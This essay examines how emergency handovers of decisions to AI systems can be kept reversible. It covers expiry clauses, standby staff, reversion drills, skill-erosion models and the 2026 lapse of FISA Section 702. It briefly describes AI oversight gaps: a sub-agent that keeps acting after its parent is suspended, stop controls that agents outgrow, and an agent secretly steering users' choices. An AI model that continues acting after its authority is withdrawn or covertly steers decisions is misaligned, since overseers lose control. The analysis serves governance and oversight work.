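# Designing emergency delegations to AI so that authority can be reclaimed

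## Emergency delegations to AI and the risk that they become permanent

Delegation is the transfer of decisions from the person or office that holds them to another party. Governments do this constantly, as when a legislature lets an agency set safety limits. An emergency delegation transfers decisions because a threat is so serious and urgent that ordinary procedures look too slow to meet it, and it is supposed to end when the emergency does. Until recently the recipient was always a person or an office, such as a president or a wartime board. It can now also be an AI system, because these systems can sort cases, allocate resources and act on computer networks without waiting for a person. For example, a health ministry short of clinicians might let an AI system assign intensive-care beds for the length of an epidemic.

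The power-holder is the office or organisation that gains from the delegation and operates the AI system under it. In this example, it is the ministry. The AI system makes the individual decisions, but the ministry chooses the system, sets its instructions and can overrule the hospitals that used to decide. Whether clinicians get these decisions back depends partly on whether the ministry wants to return them and partly on whether enough clinicians can still make them.

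### Emergency powers over AI, with AI and by AI

Discussions of AI and emergencies tend to conflate three things. The first is a government claiming emergency powers over AI, for instance to order a company to shut a model down. Two US federal bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give such powers to the Secretary of Commerce and the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

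Officials may also use AI to exercise emergency powers that they already hold. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025), a lecture on presidential power, describes a hypothetical in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the American power grid or banking system. Within hours the president invokes emergency statutes, AI surveillance covers all network traffic, and algorithms screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in perhaps 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the surveillance, and the response to the next emergency builds on it. In this scenario the president gains power, and AI makes that power easier to use.

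The following sections cover only decisions that pass to an AI system because of a crisis. A decision has passed to the system when the system, rather than an official, settles the individual case. An algorithm that flags a suspicious payment is assisting if an officer then decides whether to freeze the account, but the decision has been delegated if the system freezes the account before any officer looks at it. Rozenshtein's scenario could shift from assistance to delegation without any change in the law, because the officers could not keep up with the flags.

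### Why a crisis invites the handover, and why it may stay

Speed is the most obvious reason to hand decisions to a machine. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review the flag three minutes later, but the company took a further two and a half hours to stop the run. The agent could have kept acting throughout. An automatic cut-off would have avoided that delay, but it would also have let software decide when to stop other software.

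The number of flags to review creates the same pressure. At Anthropic, another AI developer, people read about 50 flagged records of agent activity a week. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, clearing them at that pace would take about 100 weeks. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that they would work fast enough. They expect long queues to push companies towards letting AI agents intervene directly by killing jobs or withdrawing access.

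A crisis can also leave an organisation short of staff, because people fall ill, leave, or are needed in two places at once. A system that lets a few people do the work of many then becomes hard to refuse. Rozenshtein gives the example of Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for analysing video with AI, where 20 people now do what once took 2,000. The same reduction in staff makes the handover hard to reverse, since an organisation that had shrunk to 20 analysts would need 2,000 to take the task back by the old method.

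Political incentives then favour leaving things as they are. Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013) lists reasons why anti-terrorism laws outlast the attacks that prompted them, and most would also apply to an AI system. The measure may work, so that ending it would bring back the danger. It may prove useful against threats that nobody had in mind at the start. Agencies would lose staff, money and political support if it ended. The official who ends it also takes a personal risk, because if an attack follows within a week, the public will blame that official even if the repeal had nothing to do with it. Givens presents these as possible causes and does not claim to prove them.

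### The ratchet claim

The idea that governments permanently keep some of the power they gain in a crisis is called the ratchet effect. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave it its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), on the growth of the US federal government through two world wars and the Great Depression. On several common measures, he found that government grew suddenly at the start of each great crisis and shrank afterwards. But it usually remained larger than it had been before the crisis, and larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its old rate.

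The comparison with the old growth path matters because government was growing anyway. Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 and grows by 2% a year. A crisis then pushes it to 200, and by the end of the fifth year it has fallen back to 130. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the crisis explains about 20 points of the increase and ordinary growth explains the other 10. Higgs also requires the gap to last. If government later grew so slowly that the two paths met again, the crisis would have had only a temporary effect on its size, however large.

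Higgs was less interested in government spending than in scope, the range of decisions that government takes over. Hiring more soldiers at market wages makes a government bigger, while conscripting them takes a decision away from the men concerned. Conscription also hides part of the cost of the war, because conscripts' low pay is never recorded as a tax. Similarly, a ministry that buys software to advise its clinicians spends more money, while one that lets the software assign beds transfers authority to it.

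Higgs argues that the scope of government does not return to where it was after a crisis partly because agencies created in the crisis acquire staff and clients who resist closure. The staff also hold most of the expertise needed to judge whether the agency is still worth having. He thought this explanation true but too narrow to account for changes in court doctrine or in what the public will tolerate, and he put more weight on learning. Officials who run a controlled economy get better at it as they improve their information systems and allocation rules, while learning about how to make the market work better more or less stops. Citizens notice that the disasters they were warned about have not arrived, and some of them build careers in the new arrangements. Emergency laws can also remain available after the crisis. In 1917 Congress gave the president control over gold and foreign exchange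 in the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime measure, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same Act to close every bank in the country.

The learning argument seems to fit AI fairly well. A system that handles a task throughout a crisis accumulates data, corrections and connections to other systems, while the people who used to do the task stop practising. But this is an inference from a history of price controls and rationing, and it needs evidence about AI.

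### Posner and Vermeule's reply

The best-known critics of the ratchet are two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) challenge the constitutional version of the claim, in which each emergency leaves the president with more power than before. Their main objection is that the theory lacks a mechanism. Congress can withdraw a power it has granted, so supporters of the theory have to explain why power rises easily but does not fall. Executive power has grown over the long run, but Posner and Vermeule think technological and demographic change explain this better than a series of emergencies does. They also point to a possible trend in the other direction, the rise of individual rights. They nonetheless reject the "libertarian ratchet" that some scholars propose, in which wars produce ever greater respect for civil liberties.

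They are also associated with the more factual claim that emergency powers do get rolled back. *The Longest Battle*, Posner's review of the historian Mary Dudziak's book on wartime, makes a mild version of this claim, that American limits on liberty have varied enormously from war to war and some have faded over time. *Executive Action*, a Washington Examiner review of the pair's work, claims far more strongly that "restrictions have never outlasted emergencies" because courts and Congress reassert themselves once the worst danger is over. Its example is the Supreme Court's decision to stop President Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

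The claim that emergency powers never become permanent is too strong, and Posner and Vermeule's own work includes counterexamples. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) traces social security, labour regulation and the administrative state to the Great Depression, and the modernisation of the US army to the Civil War. All of these outlasted the crisis by generations. Posner and Vermeule argue that such changes are often good, because an emergency can break up a status quo that deserved to go. Vermeule (2008) grants that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States. Some emergency powers recede and others stay for decades, so neither side's general claim fits the record.

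Posner and Vermeule's argument that permanence is not always bad applies directly to AI. The AI system in the epidemic may assign beds better than exhausted clinicians did, and the ministry might be right to keep it. But it would be wrong for the arrangement to become permanent because nobody had to decide whether it should. The safeguards discussed below are best understood as ways to force that decision.

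Legal powers are comparatively easy to take back. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, the companies still had their managers and could run the mills. A ministry that withdraws an AI system's authority over hospital beds needs enough clinicians on shift who remember how to allocate them, and current information in a form they can use. Even if courts and legislatures are quite good at taking back powers, as Posner and Vermeule think, that is little evidence that an organisation can take back a task.

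### How much passes to AI without any emergency

Higgs's comparison with the old growth path is harder to apply to AI, because delegation to AI is already growing quickly without emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean AI companies delegating their own research and development to AI agents inside the company, and they divide it into carrying out the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions.

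AI companies have already delegated much of their work to AI. By November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. The companies report these figures voluntarily, and each uses its own measures.

AI companies have delegated review almost as far. OpenAI's reporting implies that people reviewed between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding-agent sessions for safety. Pistillo and colleagues estimate the share for Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or at most one in a million. These figures cover only dedicated safety review, so engineers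 may still look at some of the rest when they check their own agents' output. But when something goes wrong out of the engineers' sight, detecting it will almost always depend first on other software.

Decision-making is the least advanced component. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff and safety committees still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. In their executive summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that safety assessments and deployment decisions are "increasingly handed off", but the evidence in the body of the report supports a weaker claim. It shows agents choosing experiments and leading a growing share of projects (26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February), but not authorising deployments. Humans still hold formal authority, the legal right to decide. Effective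 authority, the practical power to determine what happens, is harder to locate. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

All of this happened without a crisis. Competition drove it, along with Amdahl's law, which says that the steps nobody has sped up limit how fast a whole process can run. If people keep 20% of the work and automation cuts the time for the rest to almost nothing, the process runs at most five times as fast as before. At 10% the limit is ten times, and at 5% it is twenty. Each step that people give up therefore speeds up the process more than the one before it. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

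Posner and Vermeule's doubt about causes also applies to emergency delegations to AI. Suppose a company or ministry comes out of a crisis with AI making far more of its decisions than before. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, and whoever holds power can always claim that all of it would have. "Return to normal" then has no agreed meaning unless someone recorded, at the handover, which decisions moved because of the crisis and who held them before.

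### Four safeguards

Four safeguards might keep an emergency delegation temporary. An expiry clause, or sunset, ends the delegation on a set date unless someone with the authority to renew it decides to do so. A standby workforce keeps enough people trained, equipped and informed to take the task back. Reversion drills have those people do the real task without the AI system at planned intervals, to show whether they can. A terminating body, independent of the power-holder, has the power to declare the emergency over.

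Each of these safeguards addresses a different reason that delegations persist. The expiry clause deals with political inertia. Givens argues in the Harvard National Security Journal that an official risks almost nothing by letting a measure lapse but can risk a great deal by repealing it. The workforce and the drills address the loss of skill that Higgs's learning argument would predict. The independent body is there because someone has to judge when an emergency has ended, and a power-holder has an interest in the answer.

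But a power-holder who wants to keep the delegation can resist all of these safeguards. It can ask for renewal whenever the delegation is due to expire, let the standby staff move into other jobs, postpone the drill as too dangerous, or give too little information to the body that can end the delegation. Even a well-meaning power-holder may do the same under pressure of work. Each safeguard should therefore be judged on whether it would hold up, based on what happened when governments put expiry dates on emergency laws, when agencies introduced technology for a temporary purpose, and when operators of automated infrastructure had to go back to running it by hand.

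## What it takes to reclaim delegated authority

An expired permission does not by itself return a decision to people. If the order that lets an AI system assign hospital beds lapses on Friday, the software may go on assigning them on Saturday, or it may stop and leave nobody who knows how to do the job. Delegated authority is reclaimable only if four conditions hold together:

1. The legal permission ends.
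2. The system actually stops, along with any other software acting on its behalf.
3. People can do the task.
4. Someone entitled to decide has the information to do so, starting with the fact that the decision is now theirs.

A ministry that meets all four conditions can reclaim its authority but may still choose to keep the system. The definition excludes only an arrangement that continues because the ministry has no alternative. Reclaiming authority also does not reverse what the system has already done. A hospital that has transferred a patient on the system's instruction regains control only over future decisions. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in AI agents that act for users, people can undo an agent's action only if its designers preserved what the reversal requires.

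The closest established idea to reclaimable authority is meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) defines it as a combination of human understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that investigators can trace to a person. That idea mostly concerns control over a running system, but reclaiming authority also depends on what people can do once the system is off.

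The four safeguards serve these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Safeguard that serves it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The permission ends | Expiry clause, and a terminating body if the power-holder would keep renewing | The system keeps running anyway |
| The system stops | Reversion drill, which shows whether it does | The drill misses connections that its planners did not know about |
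| People can do the task | Standby workforce, with drills to test it | Staff leave or lose practice between drills |
| Someone entitled to decide has the information | Terminating body, with drills to test whether notice reaches staff | The power-holder controls the evidence |

Whether the system stops depends on how engineers built and connected it. None of the four safeguards makes it stop, though a drill can reveal that it fails to.

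### When the permission ends but the system continues

When an official's appointment ends, the official usually stops working, so permission and activity end together. Software keeps running until someone changes it, and the law sometimes allows this, as when surveillance collection continued after the law behind it expired. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Shutting down one copy of a system may not stop the process, because other copies may be running and other programs may already be acting on its outputs.

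*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, gives a hypothetical example from military logistics. An operator suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface confirms the order. But the system had passed part of the job to a second software agent, which keeps issuing changes through a separate service while the operator believes the system has stopped.

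A stop control can also lose its effect without anyone tampering with it. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery network run by AI agents in which every dispatch needs a fresh route. The supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time the agents save verified routes for reuse and learn to repair broken communication links, which makes deliveries faster. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, vehicles enter the closed region anyway. Every agent has acted within its role, and nothing in the usual measures of performance and compliance indicated the problem beforehand. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective".

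Han and Boyle propose moving the control to the last step, so that no vehicle leaves without a current authorisation for its region, and testing this gate before the old control fails. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a check that blocks any bed assignment once the ministry's permission has lapsed. The gate works only if every dispatch passes through it, and Han and Boyle have not yet tried it on a running system.

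### A grid without dispatchers and a hospital without notice

Suppose a government lets an AI system dispatch the national grid during a cyberattack, which means deciding from minute to minute which power stations run and at what output. The permission expires at midnight on 31 March. The legislature has declined to renew it, engineers are ready to disconnect the system, and the grid operator knows it is about to resume dispatch. But the human dispatchers left over the winter and nobody trained replacements. The operator can cut power to part of the country, put untrained people at the controls, or leave the system running unlawfully. The legislature would most likely foresee this and pass an extension before midnight.

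The expiry clause in this example works as its drafters intended, but it returns only formal authority. The AI system keeps effective authority because nobody else can run the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a general risk of dependence, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access to the machine but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

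Grid dispatchers could meet the requirement that people do the task without calculating everything by hand. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in financial firms, accepts either a manual process or an older rules-based program as a fallback. It seems right to count the grid as reclaimed if dispatchers can run it with conventional automation that does not depend on the AI system. The service may also be slower or simpler than before, within limits that someone has to set.

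The hospital has the opposite problem. Its emergency order has lapsed, and the ministry has switched the software from assigning beds to recommending them. Enough clinicians on each shift still know how to allocate beds. But the ministry announced the change in a notice that never reached the wards, and the screen looks the same as before. The clinicians now have the legal authority to decide, but they go on sending patients to the beds on the screen, so in practice the software still allocates beds.

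Better training would not fix this, so information is a separate condition from the ability to do the task. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, calls for an explicit record of who held control, when it changed and whether the recipient took it up. Without this record, each side may expect the other to act. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes a similar log that links each decision to whoever was in charge at the time, and a timer that forces a human review after a maximum period. For the hospital, a line on the screen naming who now decides might be enough.

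Clinicians need more than the knowledge that they may decide if their only current information about the wards is the AI system's own ranking of patients. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever selects the options and evidence can shape a decision without having the final say. They consider human approval meaningful only when the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and override the recommendation in practice. The same problem arises when a legislature votes on renewal and all its evidence comes from the ministry that runs the system.

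The available evidence may also fail to show that the task should be taken back. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that becomes steadily less accurate because the firm's customers have changed, but still returns answers on time and in the right format. Monitors that look for outages therefore detect no problem. Similarly, a bed-allocation system could get worse for months without anyone entitled to decide seeing a reason to step in.

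### Stopping the system and carrying on without it

People who promise human oversight of AI often mean override, the ability to stop or overrule the system. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, distinguishes this from fallback, the ability to carry on the work afterwards. In its example of an electricity control room, operators who no longer practise the task and have lost their alternative sources of information have override without fallback, so switching off the AI may simply remove a capability they depend on.

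Han and Boyle express the distinction mathematically by scoring each possible intervention on risk, the worst-case probability that the system still does what the supervisor has forbidden, and service, the amount of useful work that continues. An intervention is feasible only if its risk is no higher than a ceiling, ε, and its service is no lower than a floor, u. Total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero, and leaving the system alone does the reverse. Authority is reclaimable in their sense only while at least one available intervention passes both tests. In an emergency delegation, that intervention will usually be for trained people to take over.

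Whoever sets the service floor therefore strongly influences whether a return looks possible. If the ministry insists that clinicians match the AI system's speed from the first day, no handback will qualify. Han and Boyle note that someone must be explicitly responsible for setting the two limits, because this determines whose risk and whose service count. The Mail & Guardian piece suggests identifying in advance a "Minimum Decision Capability", the smallest set of people, information, communications and procedures that can keep essential decisions going. If a legislature fixed that minimum when it approved the delegation, the ministry could not raise it later to avoid giving the task back.

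Han and Boyle also propose that different parties hold the rights to restrict and restore a system, since stopping it needs less evidence than restarting it. A dispatcher could then cut off the AI system at once on thin evidence, while the operator would need independent approval to reconnect it. This makes override quicker, but if nothing can take over from the AI system, cutting it off would only bring the blackout sooner.

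Shelby argues that a fallback that an organisation has documented but not resourced is not a control, and that the human route has to be staffed, competent and regularly exercised. One of his examples is a firm that uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a contact centre that could handle the calls. He thinks the main risk is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it can no longer take over, which can happen even if the assistant never fails or changes.

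### Four conditions at once

All four conditions must hold together, so the overall chance can be poor even when each condition is fairly likely to hold. As an illustration only, suppose that each condition independently has a 0.8 probability of holding on the day the delegation should end. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Making one of them certain raises this only to about 0.51.

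The four conditions are probably not independent, however, because the power-holder influences all of them. A ministry that trains its standby staff properly is probably also careful about disconnecting software and notifying wards, while a careless one is likely to fail in several ways at once. If half of all ministries are careful and meet each condition with probability 0.95, and the other half are careless and meet each with probability 0.65, the average for each condition is still 0.8, but the chance that all four hold rises to about 0.50. If the conditions always held or failed together, that chance would be 0.8.

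Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A hospital that spends money on standby clinicians has less left for testing whether the software shuts down. If each of the four conditions is 80% likely and no two ever fail together, the chance of meeting all four falls to 0.2. The individual probabilities therefore establish only that the joint probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. For example, a network failure that makes it urgent to replace the AI system could also prevent managers from calling in the standby crew. The figure of 0.8 might therefore be accurate on an ordinary day but far too high in such an emergency.

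History gives some support for treating the conditions as a set. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that emergency authority, from the Roman dictatorship to modern constitutions, has tended to expand and become normal when any one of the conditions that kept it stable weakened. That claim rests on a broad reading of history, not a count of cases, and the paper's conditions are not the same as the four here.

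### Why the cost of reversion rises

Reversion, the return of the task to people, gets harder with time. Suppose a service needs 60% of its original human capacity to run without the AI system, and loses 5% of its remaining human capacity each month. Both staff turnover and forgetting can contribute to this loss. If 3% of trained staff leave each month and the rest lose 2% of their skill, the combined loss is about 5%.

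| Months since the handover | Capacity remaining | Compared with the 60% needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 14 points above |
| 10 | 60% (just under) | at the line |
| 12 | 54% | 6 points below |
| 18 | 40% | 20 points below |
| 24 | 29% | 31 points below |

After about ten months, the staff can no longer run the service themselves. If the permission expires at twelve months, the legislature can refuse to renew it, but the staff can't take over. A six-month expiry clause leaves some time to reclaim the service, but only if the legislature lets the permission lapse, because a single renewal extends it to month twelve.

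Honest officials can renew a delegation forever. For example, an epidemic may have mostly passed by month six, but a few hospitals are still struggling, so the official in charge reasonably renews the AI system's permission as a precaution. At month twelve the epidemic is over, but she renews again because handing back the task would leave the service short of capacity, and patients would suffer while staff retrained. By month eighteen that shortfall would be more than three times as large, which makes the case for renewal even stronger.

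Each time, the official may be right that returning the task now would do more harm over the next six months than waiting. But her comparison leaves out that waiting makes every later return more harmful. This increasing harm is a reason to return the task early if she has committed to returning it eventually, but a reason never to return it if she hasn't. She can keep delaying without wanting more power, or even fearing blame in the way Givens describes.

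Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, finds a similar trap in a mathematical model of a population of workers. Each worker has a skill between 0 and 1, which rises with practice and falls with reliance on AI. Work done without AI is worth the worker's skill, work done with AI is worth a fixed amount, and workers tend to copy peers whose work is worth more. In the simplest version of the model, a population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1, and so more than expert work. Under the default settings, once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the population goes back to working without it only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32. Between these two values, the population stays in whichever state it is already in.

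The simulation closest to an emergency starts with AI-assisted work worth 0.6, a value at which most workers do without it. Lambiotte temporarily raises the value to 1.2, then returns it to 0.6. After a short boost, the workers go back to their old methods. After a boost of more than about 16 time units, or roughly 16 weeks if workers reconsidered their choice about once a week, they tend to stay with AI even though its value is back at 0.6. The result is theoretical, and the simulated workers choose for themselves. A ministry can order all its staff to switch back on the same day, but the order would not restore the skill they had lost.

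An organisation could avoid the trap by paying to keep its people in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models why it might not. When the AI system does the work better, involving a worker lowers output today, and the worker is useful as a fallback only if the system fails, which happens less often the more reliable it is. A system that performs well throughout an emergency therefore weakens the financial case for keeping the staff who could replace it. In the model, greater reliability can also strengthen that case, because workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails.

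### What would make the model wrong

The ten-month deadline depends heavily on the assumed rate of loss. At 2% a month, the service would last about 25 months before its capacity fell below 60%, and at 10% it would last less than five. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) fitted rates to earlier studies of measured skill loss and obtained 0.2% a month for airline pilots, 1% a month for people who navigate by GPS, and 2% a week for doctors performing AI-assisted colonoscopies. At those rates, capacity would fall to 60% after about 21 years for the pilots, four years for the GPS users and six months for the doctors. Each rate rests on a single measured decline, and the pilots' figure treats the share of pilots who failed a test as the share of skill lost. The range is more informative than any single value, and it suggests that one expiry period will not suit every task.

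Human capacity may not decline steadily either. Staff who still do part of the work may level off at a lower but adequate standard. If capacity settled at 70%, for example, the deadline would never arrive. Park and colleagues' model predicts that reserving 20% of tasks for people working without AI would preserve 92% more capability than in their baseline simulation, though nobody has tested this in an organisation. Capacity can also collapse suddenly, for instance if managers cut the standby team in a month-three budget round.

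The 60% threshold can also change. If the AI system lets a hospital admit twice as many patients, 60% of the old capacity will no longer be enough, and the point of no return will come sooner. But the public might accept longer waits for a few months, in which case a smaller staff would be enough.

Finally, the model assumes that a service cannot recover once it falls below the 60% line. If staff can relearn the task in a few weeks, the transition will be difficult but the loss won't be permanent. In Lambiotte's model, the speed of relearning determines whether the population can return, while the speed of forgetting affects how easily it slips into dependence. Legislators choosing an expiry date therefore need an estimate of both. If retraining takes four months and a ministry starts it only when the permission lapses, there will be four months in which the AI system is not allowed to do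 the work and the staff are not yet competent to do it.

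## Automatic expiry unless renewed: the record in emergency law

An expiry clause is the easiest of the four safeguards to adopt because a legislature can write it in a single sentence. The clause sets a date on which the power ends unless it is renewed, and only a body other than the power-holder can renew it. For example, if the order that lets the ministry's software assign hospital beds expires on 30 June, the ministry loses that permission on 1 July unless the legislature has voted to extend it.

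Many laws have weaker provisions that resemble automatic expiry. A review clause requires someone to report on a power or debate it by a certain date, but the power continues whatever they conclude. Other laws set an end date but let the power-holder extend it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, for example, the president can continue a national emergency each year.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who can keep the power going |
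|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause with affirmative renewal | The power ends | The legislature or another independent body |
| End date that the power-holder can extend | The power ends | The power-holder alone |
| Review clause | The power continues | Nobody needs to do anything |

### Choices in drafting

Drafters first have to choose how long the power lasts. A short period forces frequent votes, but it may end before anyone has evidence about how the power is working, in which case legislators will probably extend it to be safe. A long period leaves time to gather evidence, but also gives dependence on the power more time to grow. In the earlier example of a service that lost 5% of its human capacity each month, a twelve-month clause expired about two months too late.

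Drafters also have to decide who must agree to a renewal. Renewing a US federal law normally takes a majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature, so either house can end an expiring power by refusing to renew it. With every member voting, that takes 218 votes in the House of Representatives, while ending a permanent power over the president's veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. This is the main legal advantage of an expiry clause over a promise to repeal the law later.

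The law can require more than a simple majority to renew a power, perhaps 60% for the second renewal and 70% for the third. Higher thresholds make routine renewal harder, but they also let a minority end a power during a real emergency.

Two other choices get less attention. One is whether legislators must vote on renewal separately or can attach it to another bill. The other is whether the law has a carry-over clause, which lets activity already authorised continue after the power expires. Both mattered a great deal in the case of Section 702, described below.

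### Four premises

The argument that expiry clauses keep emergency powers temporary depends on four premises:

1. If nobody acts, the power ends.
2. Once the crisis has passed, nobody is likely to act.
3. If someone does propose renewal, legislators will examine how the power has worked.
4. When the power ends, the activity that it authorised ends too.

Under an expiry clause, inaction ends the power by definition. The other premises are predictions about how officials and legislators will behave, and they could be wrong.

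Critics also object that an expiry date can make a drastic law easier to pass, because legislators who would reject a permanent power may accept a temporary one and then renew it out of habit. Another objection is that a useful power can lapse by accident or because of an unrelated dispute.

### Section 702 and the votes of 2026

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It is an imperfect analogue of an emergency delegation because Congress did not pass it to deal with one particular crisis. But Congress gave it an automatic repeal date when enacting it in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).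 It expired in June 2026 although officials describe it as indispensable, which makes it an unusually direct test of an expiry clause on a power the government badly wanted to keep.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search for them without a warrant. For almost two decades, legislators from both parties have tried to require a court's approval for each search.

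That dispute prevented a long renewal in the spring of 2026. In April, Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections helped defeat five-year and 18-month extensions, and Congress passed two short extensions instead. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes the second, a 45-day measure that the House approved 261–111 a few hours before the deadline. A day earlier, the House had passed a longer renewal with modest reforms, including criminal penalties of up to five years for deliberate misuse. Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026), a newsletter article.

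A compromise still looked possible until early June, when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that Democrats who had long supported Section 702 then refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice, because they feared he would use the data against political opponents. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension, 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against it and only seven Democrats voted for it. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

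The clause worked as written, and no majority had to vote for repeal. But the crisis had not passed, and few of those who let the power lapse thought it had. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the programme "truly a life-or-death issue". The law expired because the legislators who could have renewed it did not trust the person about to run the programme.

This complicates Givens's point that an official risks almost nothing by letting a measure lapse. Supporters of a power spend the weeks before a well-known deadline warning of what will happen if it expires, so letting it lapse becomes a visible choice that officials can be blamed for. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. A power that few people have heard of seems much more likely to expire quietly.

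### Why the collection continued

The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and last did so on 17 March 2026. Congress had written a carry-over clause for this situation, under which any order, authorisation or directive issued before the repeal "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the law lapsed.

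The length of the carry-over, 278 days, depends on when the court last acted. If the court had given its approval the day before the repeal, collection could have continued for almost a year, and if the approval had been about to run out, the carry-over would have lasted only a few days. The government applies for these approvals, so it has some influence over how long its power lasts. The court's approval in March came only weeks before the law was originally due to expire in April. The timing may have followed the ordinary yearly cycle, but a power-holder that expected to lose a vote would have good reason to apply early.

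Some legislators doubted that the carry-over clause would hold. Himes said nobody had ever tested it in court. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that companies would lose their protection against lawsuits and stop cooperating. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that wants stronger privacy rules, answers both concerns. A previous law expired in 2008, and Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under it. The court ruled that the order was still valid and made Yahoo comply. Congress then strengthened the clause. Companies that refuse a valid order face fines of $250,000 a day or more.

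The Brennan Center wanted legislators to hold out for reform, so it had an interest in reassuring them. But the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress and takes no side, agrees on the main points. The protection against lawsuits continues for every directive issued before the repeal, and the court can still enforce those directives. The Service adds that the 2008 case concerned the earlier law's carry-over clause, which was worded somewhat differently. The appeal court also affirmed that ruling without deciding whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. So Himes was right that nobody had tested the current clause, though the closest precedent went against him.

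Events so far have supported the Brennan Center. In November Jay Clayton, by then Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. Banner and Backbone, citing The Intercept, reports this and adds that Clayton still wanted a prompt renewal in case companies began to refuse. His testimony is unusually good evidence, because an official asking Congress to restore a power would normally want to report that the lapse had done harm.

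### What a harmless lapse did to the negotiations

A month after the lapse, legislators had moved on to other business. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) attributes the loss of urgency partly to continued collection. Republican Representative Derrick Van Orden said, "I would say [FISA] is sort of dark, it's not really dark."

The carry-over clause let surveillance continue after the power expired, at least for nine months, but it also helped the expiry clause work by making it easier for legislators to refuse an extension. Legislators who believe that surveillance of terrorists will stop at midnight are under great pressure to accept whatever bill is available, and the Brennan Center cited the carry-over clause to argue that they didn't need to give in. Without the clause, Congress might well have passed another short extension in June.

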